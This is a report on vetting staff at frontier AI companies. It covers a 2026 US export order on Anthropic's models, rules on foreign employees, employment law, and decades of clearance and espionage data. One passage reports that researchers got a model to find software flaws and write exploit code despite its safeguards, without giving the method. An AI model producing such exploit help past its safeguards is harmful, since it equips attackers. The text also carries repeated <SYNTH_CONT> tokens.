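All of these also happen in ordinary friendships, romances and sales pitches, so a company that treated each one as a threat would soon frustrate its staff. The advice is probably most useful for prompting employees to talk to the security team early, before they have done anything embarrassing enough to hide. This works only if employees aren't penalized for reporting an approach, because an engineer who expects to lose access after mentioning a strange message will not mention the next one.

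This kind of training fits the Alfozan case poorly. According to prosecutors, he already knew the person trying to recruit him, who offered him a job in his own country and appealed to his loyalty to it. AI engineers often receive job offers, and few would think to report one to security. Companies could ask staff with access to sensitive work to report offers from foreign governments or state-backed firms, as government employees with clearances often have to report foreign contacts. An employee who was tempted might say nothing, but colleagues who had received similar offers could still alert the company to a recruitment campaign.

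There is little public evidence on how well these measures work. Most of the people recommending them sell them or used to carry them out for governments, and a spy deterred by a warning leaves no evidence. Aernout Reijmer, former head of security at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90% of the companies he knows completely ignore the risk of an executive falling for a spy. His figure is a guess, but he has seen the problem from inside a company.

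Senior people are also the hardest to protect, because they largely escape ordinary vetting.

Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, told Reuters in an article carried by The Straits Times that security teams "don't have a veto" over executives. O'Neill suggests giving others a way to step in when the boss will not listen. In most companies only the board can do that, so the security chief needs a way to reach board members without going through the chief executive.

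## The US order on Anthropic's models and the dispute over foreign staff

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. The department withdrew it on 30 June. Officials were reacting to a weakness in one model's safeguards, not to wrongdoing by any employee. Still, the order showed that the government could cut foreign engineers off from their work overnight, and it revived an argument about whether AI companies should give foreign staff access to the most capable models.

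### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government acted after learning of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

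The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

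Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its foreign employees also lost access. They were much easier to identify, because US employers must check that each new employee may work in the country.

The two sides disagree about whether the weakness justified the order. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws. If its tests are right, a foreign spy could have got the same help from models that stayed on sale. Relations were already bad, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic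 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version meant for the public.

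The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. None of its published commitments concerned staff vetting.

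Foreign engineers may not have been the target in June. But according to Just Security's summary of reporting by The Information, administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, and industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

### How a conversation becomes an export

The order reached staff in California because of the deemed-export rule, under which a company can export something without sending it anywhere. In an ordinary case, the company works through five steps:

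1. It decides whether the information is controlled. The rules cover source code and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Published research falls outside them.
2. It asks whether anyone will release the information. Opening a folder to a colleague counts, and so does explaining a design in a meeting.
3. It checks whether the colleague is a foreign person. The term leaves out US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but includes engineers on work visas.
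4. It treats the release as an export to that person's own country.
5. It checks whether sending the information to that country would need a licence. If so, and if no exception applies, it must apply for one and keep the person away from the work until an answer comes.

Suppose a French engineer and a Chinese engineer, both on work visas, are due to attend a meeting about a controlled chip design. An exception for partner countries may cover the French engineer. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so the company would need a licence before the Chinese engineer could attend. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to judge the risk that the information will end up abroad.

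The June letter cut this process short. It named the models and required a licence for every foreign person, including British engineers as well as Russian ones. The Commerce Department often sends chip exporters private letters of this kind about particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

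The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order's withdrawal left the legal questions unresolved, and the government could try to impose a similar order on another company's model.

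The rule also applies to customers. If a New York bank had built Fable 5 into an internal tool, letting a foreign analyst use that tool could have been a deemed export, as another law firm explains in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban that used their definition could miss insiders who steal from AI companies. It would not have applied to Linwei Ding, who became a permanent resident in 2021, a year before he started copying Google's files. Nor would it have applied to the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, who has been a permanent resident since 2020, before the alleged conduct began.

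### The case for keeping foreign staff out

The best argument for excluding foreign staff comes from a dispute about government laboratories. In January 2026, eleven US senators urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the Energy Department's national labs, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year.

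The senators argue that Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services, and that the Chinese state intimidates people overseas. If so, an accurate background check can still miss a risk, because it looks for bad intentions and hidden ties. An engineer with an honest CV, no debts and no wish to harm anyone could be pressured if the police can visit their parents in Chengdu. The senators add that the department can't properly vet so many people, particularly when China hides some of their links to the Communist Party.

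The risk that Chinese police will pressure a worker's family is a serious objection to relying on vetting, but it is a weaker argument for a ban based on citizenship, because the police can also visit the parents of someone who has become an American citizen. A rule meant to prevent such coercion would have to cover anyone with close family in China, which would exclude many more people and be much harder to defend in court.

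The advocacy group Humans First has pressed the issue as it applies to AI companies. Its chair, Amy Kremer, spoke to Fox News for *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026). In the remarks that Mint's *AI national security threat* carries, she says that the technology sector has far fewer federal safeguards than other industries, and that a spy can learn useful things without stealing a model, such as what a company is working on and who its partners are. These remarks do not call for a ban. Her point about partners is a good one after the alleged recordings at OpenAI, but people of any nationality could pass on such information.

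Jacob Coxon worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. In a podcast interview the next month, he said he was 90% sure that China had spies in both companies, but gave no evidence. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*.

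Coxon proposed stronger vetting, though he is sometimes counted among those who want a ban. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) gives the fullest account. He mentioned the restrictions on companies such as SpaceX as a reference point, but admitted he was not an expert on security procedures and named no specific mechanism. He also said he did not want a witch hunt. He expected a ban on Chinese citizens, and called it a little sad because they were his friends. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* attributes firmer ideas to him, including mandatory checks and potentially restrictive hiring rules like those in aerospace. Infobae's milder version is probably closer to what he said, because it quotes him more closely on this point.

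Coxon also said the companies do not run background checks on their staff for what could be a superweapon. It would be surprising if they ran no checks at all, since both signed the EU code. He may have meant that they run no checks suited to a weapon, which is easier to believe.

His 90% figure is hard to use because he worked on training, not security, and he said that people inside the companies sometimes joked about spies. A former employee might pick up a widely shared suspicion without learning whether anyone had investigated it. Still, the companies are obvious targets. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission on China that many American AI developers are relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage. It would not be surprising if at least one of their thousands of employees were passing information to a foreign government, but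 that doesn't show that a ban would stop the leak.

### The case for vetting by access and contacts

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, want companies to judge foreign employees by what they can access and whom they deal with. Companies would do this through a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on who may see controlled information and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

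An AI company would have to adapt the usual plan. An aircraft maker can log who opens a drawing because its controlled information is already in files, but an AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has written down, for instance when a tester asks an unreleased model how to make a weapon. Khawam and Schnabel therefore suggest logging what people type into internal models and what the models produce. They think most employees will never need controlled information, so the plan can concentrate on a few jobs and leave the rest alone.

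Their screening proposal borrows from US arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from defence information. In certain cases these rules let a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel, continuing business ties, or contact with a government's agents. People with more access would be screened more deeply, much as in the graded schemes that RAND and the SL5 Task Force have proposed.

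This approach would have been more likely to catch Ding than a ban on foreign persons, provided Google had repeated the screening. His job with a Beijing company and his long stay in China would have counted as contacts, regardless of his citizenship.

But screening staff for foreign contacts can amount to screening them by nationality. The arms rules cover continuing contact with a country's nationals as well as its officials, and they presume a risk where an employee has substantive contacts with certain countries, including China. That could include almost any Chinese engineer who calls home. A company that applied the test mechanically would flag nearly all its Chinese staff and hardly anyone else. To avoid that, someone has to judge whether a particular contact matters, and there is little evidence that anyone can do this reliably.

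Some staff would still be excluded. The arms rules cover the most sensitive military information, and US policy is to deny licences under them for Chinese nationals. A company can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will contain such information. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to keep some people out of work designed to draw out weapons information, such as certain biological tests, while letting them keep general access to models.

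### What restriction would cost

Opponents of restrictions say the United States would lose more in talent than it gained in security. The best-known statistics come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where AI researchers studied and worked.

| Group | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US-based AI researchers born or educated abroad (CSET) | July 2023 | About 70% |
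| Researchers publishing at leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China (MacroPolo) | 2024 | 38%, up from 29% five years earlier |
| Top AI researchers working in the US who came from China (MacroPolo) | Probably 2022 | 38%, up from 27% three years earlier |

The first 38% figure covers conference authors wherever they work, while the second covers only people at US institutions, where Americans made up 37%. Just Security reports that MacroPolo also found that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work in the United States.

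These numbers show that the field depends on immigrants, but they overstate how many people a ban would affect. The 70% includes researchers who were born in Shanghai, took a doctorate at Stanford and became American citizens, and it may also include Americans who studied at Oxford. Neither group counts as foreign persons under the export rules. Frontier developers do not publish what share of their staff are foreign persons.

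The harm from a ban would also depend on where people went. China actively recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and Lohn notes that it gains specialised knowledge by hiring talented people as well as by hacking. Opponents' strongest argument against a ban is that engineers who leave take a company's know-how with them. Expelling a thousand loyal researchers to remove one spy might give China up to a thousand people with the knowledge the spy was after, depending on how many chose to go there.

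The United States made the same mistake in 1950, when it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. But one case does not show how most people would behave, and an engineer barred from a US company today might well prefer London or Toronto to Beijing.

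A more modest version of the argument doesn't require anyone to leave. Foreign researchers who lose access to the newest model can stay in their jobs but get less done. For eighteen days in June, Anthropic's foreign staff could not use Fable 5, and presumably their American colleagues had to take over any work that required it. A company that expected this to happen again would have a reason to keep foreign staff off important projects, even without a ban.

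### What US law lets an employer do

Deeper checks must comply with employment law. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to look into someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report.

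Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. His concern is reasonable, since a foreign service could send several applicants and use their reports to learn which parts of each cover story had held up.

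The law does not clearly make such checks impossible. It covers reports from outside firms, so a company with its own counterintelligence team can do much of the work itself, although it must generally hand over copies of any public records it finds. The disclosure rules also make an exception when an employer suspects an employee of wrongdoing, so Google could have hired investigators to look into Ding after the December 2023 alert without asking his permission. The objection is therefore strongest when hiring, because the company has no particular reason for suspicion at that point.

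Federal law limits what a company may do with the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin. Immigration law separately forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but it protects only citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, which leaves out engineers on temporary visas.

A company that turned away only Chinese applicants would be open to a claim of national-origin discrimination. Turning away everyone on a temporary visa would lose far more talent but be easier to defend, since the Supreme Court held in 1973 that citizenship and national origin are different things. Those applicants might still have a claim under an older civil rights statute.

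Title VII has an exception for jobs covered by a federal security programme, and the immigration provision has one for discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. A company therefore has much stronger legal grounds for excluding people when the government orders it than when it decides to do so on its own, so a ban on Chinese staff would probably have to come from the government.

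Employers can easily go too far in applying export rules. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, the company Coxon mentioned, alleging that it refused to consider refugees and people granted asylum for jobs and wrongly claimed that export law required this. Under the export rules, these people count as US persons and need no licence. The department dropped the case in 2025.

### What changes in Europe

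Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people in Europe, so a single vetting policy for all staff would have to comply with European law too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the United Kingdom has largely kept, requires a lawful reason for collecting personal data. An employee's consent is rarely enough, because someone who fears losing their job can't freely refuse. A company would normally have to show that it has a legitimate interest in the check and that the check is no more intrusive than necessary.

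A clearance-style investigation can cover special categories of data, such as political opinions, ethnic origin and health, which an employer can use only on narrow grounds. Separate rules restrict the use of criminal records. Employees can also ask for a copy of the data the company holds about them, which raises the same difficulty as the Californian law. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, must usually agree to personnel questionnaires and to software that can monitor employees.

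Discrimination law varies more. British law treats nationality as part of race, with an exception for proportionate measures to safeguard national security. The EU's racial equality directive covers ethnic origin but not different treatment based on nationality, though other EU rules protect citizens of one member state who work in another.

The June order could have conflicted directly with British discrimination law. It applied to foreign persons "wherever located", so on its face it required Anthropic to lock a British engineer in London out of the models for not being American. In Britain that would be race discrimination unless the national security exception applied, and it is uncertain whether the exception would cover an order from a foreign government. Arms exporters have had this problem for years. The US State Department introduced the test of substantive contacts in 2011 partly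 because its earlier nationality rules clashed with the discrimination laws of allied countries.

### Proposed fixes and the objections to them

The government could do the sensitive part of the check itself, which would be one way around the disclosure rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directed the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence on threats, joint exercises to test AI systems, and "assisting with personnel vetting". The officials had 120 days, until 3 October.

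It is unclear whether the deadline produced any help with vetting. The agencies could have met it without offering any, because vetting is only one of several options. The White House accord, signed four days before the deadline, contains no commitment on staff. The memorandum does not require the agencies to publish their agreements, so outsiders would struggle to tell a successful programme that officials kept quiet from no programme.

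Under the version Khawam and Schnabel favour, the company would see only a recommendation about access. This could make officials too cautious. They may face an inquiry if they clear a spy, but will probably never hear about it if they wrongly advise against an honest engineer. Over time, the safest advice for them would be to reject anyone with family in China, and the scheme would in effect become a nationality ban.

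Companies may also hesitate to take part. Anthropic would be giving details of its foreign employees to an administration that had blacklisted it and then cut those employees off from the company's models. A company on better terms with the White House might readily accept the same offer, which would leave the vetting uneven across the industry.

They also propose that Congress override the Californian law and similar state laws for certain sensitive AI jobs, leaving the protections in place for everyone else. This would not fully meet Lyons's objection, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting them over it. The Act's exception for national security investigations covers government agencies but not private companies, so Congress would have to change federal law too.

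Candidates would lose the chance to correct mistakes. The right to see a report exists because reports contain errors, which are more likely for people with common names. An investigator searching Chinese company registers for a Zhang Wei will find many. If the company can't show the engineer what it found, the engineer can't point out that the shareholder in Shenzhen is someone else. As a compromise, the company could tell the candidate the facts, such as the name of the Chinese business and the date, but withhold how the investigator found them or why they matter. A spy would still learn something, but much less than from the whole assessment.

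Khawam and Schnabel also want the government to publish a general framework on foreign access, so that companies don't have to guess the rules from letters sent to a competitor. This looks like the easiest proposal to support, since even someone who favours a ban should want companies to know about it in advance. However, foreign intelligence services would learn from a published threshold which jobs get the lightest checks.

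### The facts in dispute

Much of the dispute depends on how much more likely foreign staff are to steal a model's weights than other staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people can reach the weights, 20 of them are Chinese nationals, and each of the 20 is three times as likely to steal the weights as each of the others. Excluding the 20 would remove about 43% of the risk. Limiting access to 20 people with the same mix of nationalities would remove 80%. Exclusion would remove as much only if the Chinese nationals were 16 times as likely to steal as their colleagues. Supporters of a ban may believe that they are, but neither the senators nor Coxon has given a figure.

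The sides also disagree about whether vetting can detect people who act under pressure. The senators think it can't, while Khawam and Schnabel assume that travel, business ties and contacts give useful warning. Court cases can't settle this, because an engineer who copied one file to protect a relative might never appear in them.

It is also uncertain how much leaks through staff. Coxon himself says that China can hack the companies at any time, and he attributes a significant part of its progress to distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a better one. If he is right, removing every Chinese employee would close only one of several routes, and possibly not the main one.

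The talent argument depends on how many people would leave and where they would go. The national figures don't show this, because they record where researchers were born or educated, not what visas they hold. The companies could answer part of the question, since they know how many of the people with access to their model weights are foreign persons, and Anthropic knows what happened to its projects between 12 and 30 June.

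## Security clearances: what decades of vetting show

AI companies have almost no data on whether vetting can identify future thieves. The US government has far more, because it has granted security clearances since the early Cold War and has studied many of the people who later betrayed it. Its researchers believe that very few of these people sought access in order to spy. If so, most passed their first checks before they decided to spy.

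### How someone gets a clearance

A clearance is the government's decision that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, usually Secret or Top Secret. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold one. The applicant first fills in the SF-86, the long form that the SL5 Task Force used as a model. It covers finances, foreign ties and other personal matters. Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people such as colleagues, neighbours and former spouses.

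An adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to approve the person. To see a particular secret, an approved person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the office that holds the secret must agree that they need it for their work, as Herbig (2017) explains in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*.

Adjudicators follow the 13 guidelines in *SEAD 4*, a directive from the director of national intelligence that took effect in June 2017. The guidelines apply equally to new applicants and to people who already have access. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles most clearances, describes judging the "whole person" by weighing favourable and unfavourable information together.

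Foreign ties count against an applicant if they divide the person's loyalties or give someone a way to pressure them. Which country is involved also matters, according to the wording reproduced by FEDCAS (2019), a clearance consultancy. A sister who lives in Toronto is therefore a smaller concern than a brother who works for Chinese intelligence. Dual citizenship does not disqualify an applicant, but hiding a foreign passport might.

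Debt concerns adjudicators because the person may badly need money or lack self-control. Wealth that a salary can't explain also concerns them. They ask how the debt arose and what the person did about it, so medical bills with a repayment plan count less against a person than unpaid gambling losses. The 2017 revision added predatory lending to the circumstances that can excuse a debt, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Requirements Issued* (2017).

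The guideline on personal conduct is largely about honesty. Someone who admits to past drug use may well get a clearance, but lying about it shows dishonesty and creates a secret that a blackmailer could use. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must decide in favour of national security, even though this means turning away some people who would have been loyal.

### The Americans who spied

In 1985, a government commission asked for evidence that the usual grounds for refusing a clearance, such as heavy drinking, were related to leaking secrets. The Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, the following year. PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage, drawn mostly from open sources such as press reports and court records. The first report on the database covered 117 people, and the fourth, by Herbig in 2017, covered 209.

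Some of the 209 leaked to the press or broke export laws. Herbig counts 186 who committed "classic" espionage, which means they passed or tried to pass protected information to a foreign government. Of these, 134 (72%) held a clearance when they began. Another 10 exploited a clearance they used to have, and 20 relied on an accomplice with access.

The 72% figure does not mean that vetting fails 72% of the time. Spies tend to be people with access to secrets, and most people with that access have clearances. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many of the millions of people who have held clearances spied, including those who were never caught.

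Herbig's judgement of each person's main motive gives these totals:

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the motive in about half of all espionage cases, but since 1990 divided loyalties have been almost as common. Herbig warns that spies often describe their motives in a flattering way after their arrest, and sometimes theirs is the only account.

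Coercion was the main motive in only five of the 209 spying cases, all begun before 1980, and a lesser motive in six more. That is mildly reassuring about blackmail in general. But the database covers only American citizens, so it is weak evidence about whether China can pressure foreign engineers through parents who still live there.

Fischer, in *Treason 101*, found that the spy had foreign relatives in 39% of 148 espionage cases, and considered this substantially higher than among cleared staff in general. In most of those cases, though, the relatives played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries. Refusing clearance to everyone with foreign relatives would probably still have missed most of the spies.

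### When the intention formed

The best direct evidence on when people decide to spy comes from Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed convicted spies, most of them in prison. Fischer, in *Espionage*, reports that none of the first 30 had entered a position of trust intending to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 cases and similarly concluded that "very few" had, but gave no exact figure.

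Even if the 30 people interviewed were a random sample, finding no planted spies among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 10%. They weren't a random sample, since all of them had been careless or unlucky enough to end up in prison and had then agreed to talk. A prisoner who had lied from the start may also have hidden it, preferring to be remembered as someone who went wrong later.

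Herbig describes some spies who did plan ahead. A Cuban agent recruited Ana Montes in graduate school, and Cuban trainers had her practise for polygraph tests. She then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, became its top analyst on Cuba, and passed on secrets until her arrest in 2001. Cuban intelligence told Walter Kendall Myers to look for work that would give him access to secrets. He later got a Top Secret clearance at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for about 30 years.

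Cases like these may be rare, but both did lasting damage, and a check before hiring was the obvious chance to catch them. The Slammer interviews therefore support spending more on later checks, but not dropping the one before hiring.

### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

For decades the government repeated its investigations on a fixed schedule, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. This was too slow, because a person can go from contented to desperate between investigations. Using PERSEREC's data, Herbig (2008) found in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* that 57 of 173 spies had been through a divorce, a death or some other upheaval in the six to eight months before they began.

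Many spies could also have started and finished between two checks. Of the 67 people in the 2017 data who began after 1989, the authorities intercepted 19 before they passed anything on, 36 spied for less than five years, and only 12 spied for five years or more.

Pressure for change grew in 2013, when Aaron Alexis, a contractor who had kept his clearance through repeated investigations, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. A backlog of investigations, which had reached about 700,000 cases by 2018, added to the pressure. The government then began replacing scheduled reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial, travel and other records and alert an analyst if something changes. By late 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared staff, more than three million people. *SEAD 3*, a directive from the Security Executive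 Agent, also requires clearance holders to report certain events themselves.

Continuous vetting is much better at detecting an arrest or a bankruptcy than a change in someone's private views. It didn't stop Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guard member with a Top Secret clearance, from posting classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. An Air Force inquiry found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he had no need to see but had not fully reported it.

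### Warning signs that people saw

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, describes mistakes organisations make about insiders. Bunn and Sagan write that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

Herbig summarises one of their lessons, that managers should not assume serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Organisations that select staff carefully and prize loyalty are especially prone to this assumption. The guide's example is the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, who insisted on keeping Sikh bodyguards she trusted and was killed by them in 1984. Frontier developers also see their staff as a hand-picked group with a shared mission, so they may make the same mistake.

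Aldrich Ames benefited from that kind of trust at the CIA. He began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985 and is one of four Americans in PERSEREC's data who earned $1 million or more from spying. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar while his salary was less than $70,000.

In 1989 a colleague told CIA investigators about Aldrich Ames's sudden wealth. The inquiry moved slowly, partly because the officer looking into his finances had other work, and officials accepted the explanation that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. During a routine reinvestigation in 1991, co-workers again mentioned his spending. Ames passed a polygraph the same year. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

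The guidelines list unexplained wealth among the signs adjudicators should look for. The reinvestigation found it in this case, but officials did not promptly check his bank records, which would have shown large cash deposits that his wife's family could not account for.

Bunn and Sagan also warn managers not to assume that staff follow security rules. Herbig's report gives the example of Randy Jeffries, who in 1985 worked as a messenger for a private firm that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. He had no clearance, but the firm had him tear up classified pages and put them in a dumpster in an alley. He took some home and offered them to the Soviets. The firm had lied to government auditors about its procedures, so officially he had no access to classified material. An AI company that vets its engineers could similarly overlook the people who handle its old hard drives.

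Colleagues often see trouble first, but they are reluctant to report it. People in PERSEREC's focus groups said they would report behaviour that was serious and clearly related to security. PERSEREC therefore drew up a short list of things to report, such as keeping classified papers at home, and left out more personal matters such as drinking or marital problems.

### The base-rate problem

Spies are so rare that most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be loyal. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of whether the Energy Department should screen its staff with lie detectors, illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Its example assumes 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gives reason to expect.

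The examiner has to choose how suspicious a reading must be to count as a fail. At a sensitive setting, the test catches 80% of the spies but also fails about 16% of loyal staff:

- 80% of 10 spies is 8.
- 16% of 9,990 loyal employees is about 1,598.
- In total, 1,606 people fail, and 8 ÷ 1,606 is about 0.5%, or one spy for every 201 people who fail.

At a strict setting, only about 0.4% of loyal staff fail, but so do only 20% of the spies:

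- 20% of 10 spies is 2.
- 0.39% of 9,990 loyal employees is about 39.
- In total, 41 people fail, and 2 ÷ 41 is about 5%, or one spy for every 20 or so people who fail.

The second result is worse than it looks, because eight spies pass and can now point to a clean test result.

A hypothetical AI company with 2,000 vetted staff and the same proportion of spies would have two spies. The fractions are averages over many such companies.

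| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Spies who pass | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 320 | 8 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

At the sensitive setting, the company would have to investigate about 320 people to find one or two spies. If each inquiry took a week, one investigator would need roughly seven years. At the strict setting, the company would investigate only eight people but would probably miss both spies.

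The result depends heavily on how common spies are, which nobody knows for AI companies. Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than 0.001% of people with classified access ever commit treason. At a rate of 0.001%, one in 50 companies of this size would have a spy, and about one in 20,000 people who failed at the sensitive setting would be a spy. If the company attracted 10 spies, about one in 41 people who failed would be a spy.

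Testing fewer people makes the problem easier to manage. If the company tested only the 20 people who could move raw weights, about three loyal employees would fail the test at its sensitive setting, and the company could investigate each of them properly. The Energy Department narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

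Polygraph tests sometimes catch spies. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, did not pass a routine test in October 1995, and the investigation that followed led to his arrest a year later. The National Research Council thinks that if agencies use the test at all, a bad result should prompt an investigation, as Nicholson's did, but nobody should lose their job because of that result alone.

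### Background checks are a different instrument

The percentages above describe a polygraph test, not background checks. The error rates of background checks are unknown, because an employer never learns what the people it rejected would have done and can't tell a spy who is never caught from a trustworthy employee.

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one behaviour that the adjudicative guidelines treat as a concern. But plenty of loyal people also drink, divorce or run up debts. If, for illustration, 10 of 10,000 employees were spies and a tenth of the loyal staff had shown such a behaviour, a search for these behaviours would flag eight spies and 999 innocent people. Herbig and Wiskoff therefore say that these behaviours cannot predict espionage by themselves.

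A large advantage of background checks is that investigators can often settle the questions the checks raise. If a degree looks false, they can ask the university whether it awarded it. If they suspect an undeclared job, they can look for payments and former colleagues. They have no equivalent way to follow up on a suspicious polygraph chart. Background checks therefore probably work best when they look for specific lies and worst when they try to judge character.

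### The people who never apply

Defenders of vetting reply that these statistics leave out its main benefit, because PERSEREC's database would not include people whom vetting deterred from applying. A foreign intelligence service may not bother to send an applicant who would face a long investigation, and someone with a secret to hide may look for work elsewhere.

This reply is stronger than it first appears because it changes the meaning of the Slammer result. Perhaps few spies sought clearances in order to spy because the investigation deterred most people who would have. If so, a company with light vetting could not assume that planted applicants are rare. The North Korean IT workers are some evidence for this, since many got jobs at companies that never met them in person.

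There is little direct evidence of deterrence. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deters some violations and some unsuitable applicants, but it based this on field reports and indirect scientific evidence. It noted that the effect depends on people believing the test works. Managers may also believe the test works and so relax other precautions.

There is better evidence that vetting can keep out someone who does apply. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, $70,000 while he tried to get a job with access to secrets. He applied to the CIA and concealed the payments and his contacts. The FBI arrested him in June 2010, before he had seen any classified documents. Herbig thinks the CIA had probably detected his deception well before his final interviews, so it's unclear how much the ordinary background check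 contributed.

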